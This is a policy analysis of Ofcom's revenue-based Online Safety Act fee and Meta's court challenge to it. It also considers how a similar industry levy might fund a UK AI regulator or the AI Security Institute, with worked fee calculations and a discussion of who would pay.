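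Ofcom favoured counting all of a group's revenue because it thought this would be simple and consistent, and would give parent companies a reason to make sure their subsidiaries comply. Google, Meta and X objected in the consultation. Meta pointed out that joint liability need not be rare, because a parent company will generally meet the test for it under Ofcom's enforcement guidance. Google argued that counting only regulated revenue across the group would still be a strong deterrent.

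The court could strike down the joint-liability rule without changing the fee, because the Act lets Ofcom use a different definition of revenue for joint liability.

The court had not ruled on Meta's case by the end of October. On 30 October it rejected a separate challenge by Meta, TikTok and X, which had argued that Ofcom's demands for data about harmful content were disproportionate (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*, 2026). X had called the demands the most burdensome it had ever received from a regulator (InternetUA, *Meta, TikTok та X програли суд проти британського регулятора*, 2026). The defeat is a mildly bad sign for Meta, but that case concerned a different power.

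### Losing on procedure or on principle

Meta has already won a case about a similar fee in the EU. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges very large platforms and search engines for supervising them. It divides the cost mainly by their average number of monthly users in the EU, which avoids the argument about worldwide revenue. It also caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its annual worldwide net income, so a company with no profit pays nothing. As Google explained in its response to Ofcom, companies that have not reached their cap pay the rest of the capped companies' shares.

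In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees for Meta and TikTok. The court held that the Commission should have set out its method of counting users in a delegated act, a form of EU legislation that the European Parliament and member states can block, rather than in the individual fee decisions. The court did not reject the idea of charging platforms for their supervision. It kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

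If the High Court found a fault in how Ofcom reached its decision, Ofcom could consult again and ask Parliament to approve new regulations, perhaps still basing the fees on worldwide revenue. If the court held that the Act does not allow Ofcom to count worldwide revenue in this way, Ofcom would have to change the basis for the fees, and only a new Act could restore the old one.

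## Proposals to charge AI companies for a UK AI regulator or the AI Security Institute

Google, Meta and Microsoft all build AI models and almost certainly owe Ofcom's online safety fee, but only because they also run search engines or social networks. A company that only sold access to its models would not owe the fee, however much it earned.

Many people want the UK to have an AI regulator, but few have said who should pay for it. Proposals to fund a regulator or the AI Security Institute (AISI) through a fee modelled on Ofcom's are hard to find.

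### AI services already under the Act

On 10 July 2026, Ofcom published a register of 39 services that have extra duties under the Online Safety Act. MLex's *Meta, Google, OpenAI face UK categorization with extra online safety requirements* names OpenAI among the companies that run these services. The register lists ChatGPT Search and an AI search assistant on Facebook in a category for search services with more than 7 million UK users a month. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the extra rules apply to ChatGPT's search function, not to ChatGPT as a whole.

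The register does not show who pays the fee, because services are listed according to their UK users and features, and the fee depends on revenue. The first year's fee was based on 2024 revenue, and OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT's search function until the end of October that year. Readers can check whether OpenAI paid in Ofcom's list of the companies it invoiced.

Even a large AI company might owe very little. Suppose a developer earns £6 billion from chatbot subscriptions and £4 billion from selling model access to businesses. If it divides its subscription revenue by type of use, and web searches make up 10% of use, £600 million counts towards its qualifying worldwide revenue (QWR). At a tariff of 0.025%, it would pay £150,000. If searches make up only 4% of use, £240 million counts, which is below the threshold, so it would pay nothing.

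The £4 billion from businesses would generally not count, because the developer is supplying a tool and its customers decide what to build with it. If a customer uses the model to run a search engine or a forum, the customer is the provider and reports the revenue. Some of the £4 billion could still count, because Ofcom asks whether a company would have earned the money without the regulated parts of its service. For example, part of the revenue from a business package might count if the package sold partly because it included the search function.

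Many chatbots are outside the Act. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, the Act does not cover a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. But the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, will bring AI chatbots under the rules on illegal content, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The details depend on ministers, who can now amend the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*.

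Chatbot companies could face new duties without owing new fees. A chatbot's own answers are not obviously user-generated content, search results or pornography, so revenue from them might not count towards qualifying worldwide revenue (QWR). Unless the new rules place those answers in one of these categories, or Ofcom changes its definition of revenue, a chatbot company could add to Ofcom's workload while other companies pay for the extra work.

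### AISI has public money but no legal powers

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within government. It tests leading models before release, briefs policymakers on new capabilities and has put more than £15 million into research grants.

Taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute (AISI), and in October 2026 the Chancellor announced another £120 million of public money for it in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package includes £100 million for a separate AI biosecurity lab, which will also get up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. AI companies therefore already support public safety work in Britain, but voluntarily and in kind. The credits probably cost the companies much less than £200 million.

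AISI cannot force a company to hand over a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents or give access to models before release. Britain has no single AI regulator and no law on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

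Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes media reports of a planned bill that would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turned AISI into an arm's-length body. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get regulatory functions, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

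The government has since become more open to intervening but has not committed to a regulator. In September 2026 the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the MPs' committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for AI. One is that independent experts should check whether developers are managing risks, possibly from inside the companies, according to the transcript published by the committee's chair (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*); these experts would need to be paid.

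### Has anyone proposed an industry fee?

The campaign group ControlAI has one of the more detailed plans. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn AISI into an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence:

- **Training:** for developers whose models take more than 10^25 calculations to train.
- **Compute:** for data centres and cloud companies that can perform more than 10^17 calculations per second.
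- **Application:** for developers building on a licensed model.

The plan does not mention a fee or a levy, or cite Ofcom, but its licences would be an obvious thing to charge for, as Ofcom charges for broadcasting licences. Licence fees would also spread the cost well beyond the leading developers, because the compute licence would cover many sites too small to train a leading model in a reasonable time. A data centre exactly at the compute threshold would need about three years at full speed to reach the training threshold.

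In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie proposes a regulator separate from AISI, with strict limits on what the two bodies tell each other. This is meant to answer an objection to any regulator, that companies might stop sharing problems with AISI if those problems could be used in enforcement. Ritchie gives no funding model, but notes that companies currently get "a useful free service" from AISI. That could be the start of an argument for charging them, though Ritchie uses it to make the point that companies may cooperate less once AISI's findings become inconvenient.

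Parliamentary committees have mostly concentrated on a regulator's powers rather than its funding. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, September 2026) reported that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted an oversight body with enforcement powers covering the whole AI supply chain. *Guardrails for growth* lists ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment. None of the ten concerns who should pay, although the committee says that Britain must provide resources for its expertise.

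The closest proposal to an AI levy concerns copyright. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026) proposes compulsory payments as a condition of training and deploying AI on British creative work. The aim is to measure the value that AI companies get from this work and redistribute it. A regulator's costs would be much easier to measure because they appear in its accounts, while nobody can easily say how much one novel or song contributed to a model's revenue.

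Neither ControlAI nor Ritchie cites Ofcom's fee, and the copyright levy has a different purpose. Someone may have suggested an Ofcom-style fee in a consultation response or in evidence to a committee, but if so, the suggestion has not become prominent in the debate.

### Could AISI charge a fee?

AISI could not impose a levy as it stands. Since the Bill of Rights of 1689, the government has needed Parliament's authority to levy money, and AISI has no statutory basis. It could ask companies to pay for tests by agreement, but this would be a poor way to raise money, because the charge would apply only to companies that volunteer their models, and they could avoid it by no longer doing so.

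Parliament could solve this by making AISI a regulator, as ControlAI wants. It could also create a separate regulator that collects the fee and pays AISI to do its testing. That would fit Ritchie's plan better, but the limits on sharing information could leave the regulator paying for tests without seeing detailed results. More simply, a ministry could collect an earmarked levy and pass the money to AISI, which could then stay a research body.

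### Who would pay?

The Online Safety Act covers services according to what people can do on them, whereas a frontier AI law would probably define its scope by model. Labour's manifesto proposal was aimed at a handful of companies, while the supply chain described by the human rights committee could include thousands, so the number of companies paying could vary far more than it did for Ofcom.

Most of these companies would be foreign. The MPs' committee points out that American and Chinese firms develop the majority of the most advanced models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Ofcom has the same difficulty with online platforms, but the biggest platforms sell advertising and have offices in Britain. A developer that releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may earn nothing in Britain. Under a UK revenue exemption like the one in Ofcom's scheme, it would pay no fee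 even if its model caused the regulator more work than any other, and its competitors would pay for that work.

The revenue threshold also works less well for AI. Ofcom's £250 million threshold exempts smaller businesses, which makes sense for online safety because Ofcom would otherwise have to bill thousands of forums. But a well-funded AI start-up could train a very powerful model before it had anything to sell, and if fees were based on an earlier year's revenue, as Ofcom's are, its first bill would come later still. A threshold based on computing power would cover the company during training. The regulator could use computing power to decide which companies to regulate and revenue to decide how much each pays, with a small fixed charge for developers that have no revenue yet.

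### Which revenue would count?

Nearly all the revenue of a company that sells only AI would count. Deciding what should count is much harder for a technology group that uses AI to choose adverts, rank search results and run its cloud business.

Suppose an AI company has £30 billion of revenue and a technology group has £300 billion. The group says that only its £15 billion from selling AI products should count. The regulator thinks the group would not have earned £120 billion of its revenue without AI. If the two companies have to cover £60 million of costs between them, the choice of definition matters a great deal:

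| The group's AI revenue | AI company pays | Technology group pays |
|---|---|---|
| £15 billion | £40 million | £20 million |
| £120 billion | £12 million | £48 million |

Ofcom's test is whether the company would have earned the money anyway, which suggests using the larger figure. Counting only direct sales of AI would be simpler, but it would favour groups that give AI away inside other products. Whichever definition Parliament or a regulator chose, somebody would have good reason to challenge it, as Meta has challenged Ofcom's.

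### What the fee might come to

The rate would be AISI's annual cost divided by the developers' combined revenue. As an illustration, take the extra £120 million as the cost to recover, and assume that the leading developers have £75 billion of revenue between them:

| If the £120 million covers | Annual cost | Share of £75 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | 0.16% |
| Three years | £40 million | 0.05% |

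AISI's existing budget would be an additional cost, and each further £10 million a year would add about 0.013 percentage points to the rate. The AI rate would be higher than Ofcom's 0.02% to 0.03% mainly because the cost would be spread over £75 billion of revenue, compared with the £350 billion or more that Ofcom expected its fee-payers to have.

Even 0.16% is a small charge. A developer with £30 billion of revenue would pay £48 million. In a debate on AI legislation in June 2026, a member of the House of Lords said that Britain was hesitating because it feared impeding growth (Parallel Parliament (2026)). A fee of this size would hardly impede growth by itself, though the rules it paid for might.

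MPs made a similar comparison in 2024, when the government gave regulators £10 million to improve their AI expertise. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK’s unique AI regulatory model survive its election* quotes a committee's calculation that if 14 regulators split the money equally, each would get about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. The full £10 million would therefore have been about 0.12% of that turnover.

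### Could the fee pay for research?

Parliament could let an AI fee pay for research, as it did with Ofcom's Online Safety Act fees. It would be harder to decide which parts of the AI Security Institute's work companies should fairly pay for.

Testing a company's model before release is close to ordinary regulation, and the company benefits from it. Telling ministers how terrorists might use AI is closer to national security, which taxpayers normally fund. Research grants fall between the two. For online safety, Kendall restated the principle that companies should cover "the costs of regulation", but much of what AISI does is not regulation.

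A supporter of the fee could reply that AISI would have little to study if the companies were not building these models. This argument is reasonable, but it goes further than the one the government made for Ofcom. The fee would also require a firm limit on AISI's spending, because there is always more research to fund, whereas a regulator's work depends roughly on how many companies it oversees and what they do. The Treasury already caps Ofcom's total spending, and companies would surely want at least as strict a cap on AISI's.

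### Depending on a few companies

Meta's worry about a large payer appearing to get special treatment would apply even more to an AI regulator with only a few fee-payers, some of which also compete for government contracts.

The usual reply is that a statutory fee is compulsory. A company cannot withhold it because it dislikes a test result, and a cost-recovery rule would let the regulator collect any shortfall from other companies later. By this reasoning, the model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily offered the biosecurity lab are more worrying than a fee would be, because the companies could presumably decline to renew them.

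The reply is weaker if a company can leave Britain. If three companies split a £60 million bill equally and one withdraws, the other two pay £30 million each instead of £20 million. Ministers would also worry about losing access to a leading model, even if the remaining companies covered the full bill.

AISI already depends on AI companies in a more immediate way, because it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. A company could put pressure on AISI by no longer sharing its models. A legal right of access would change that, but a fee would not.
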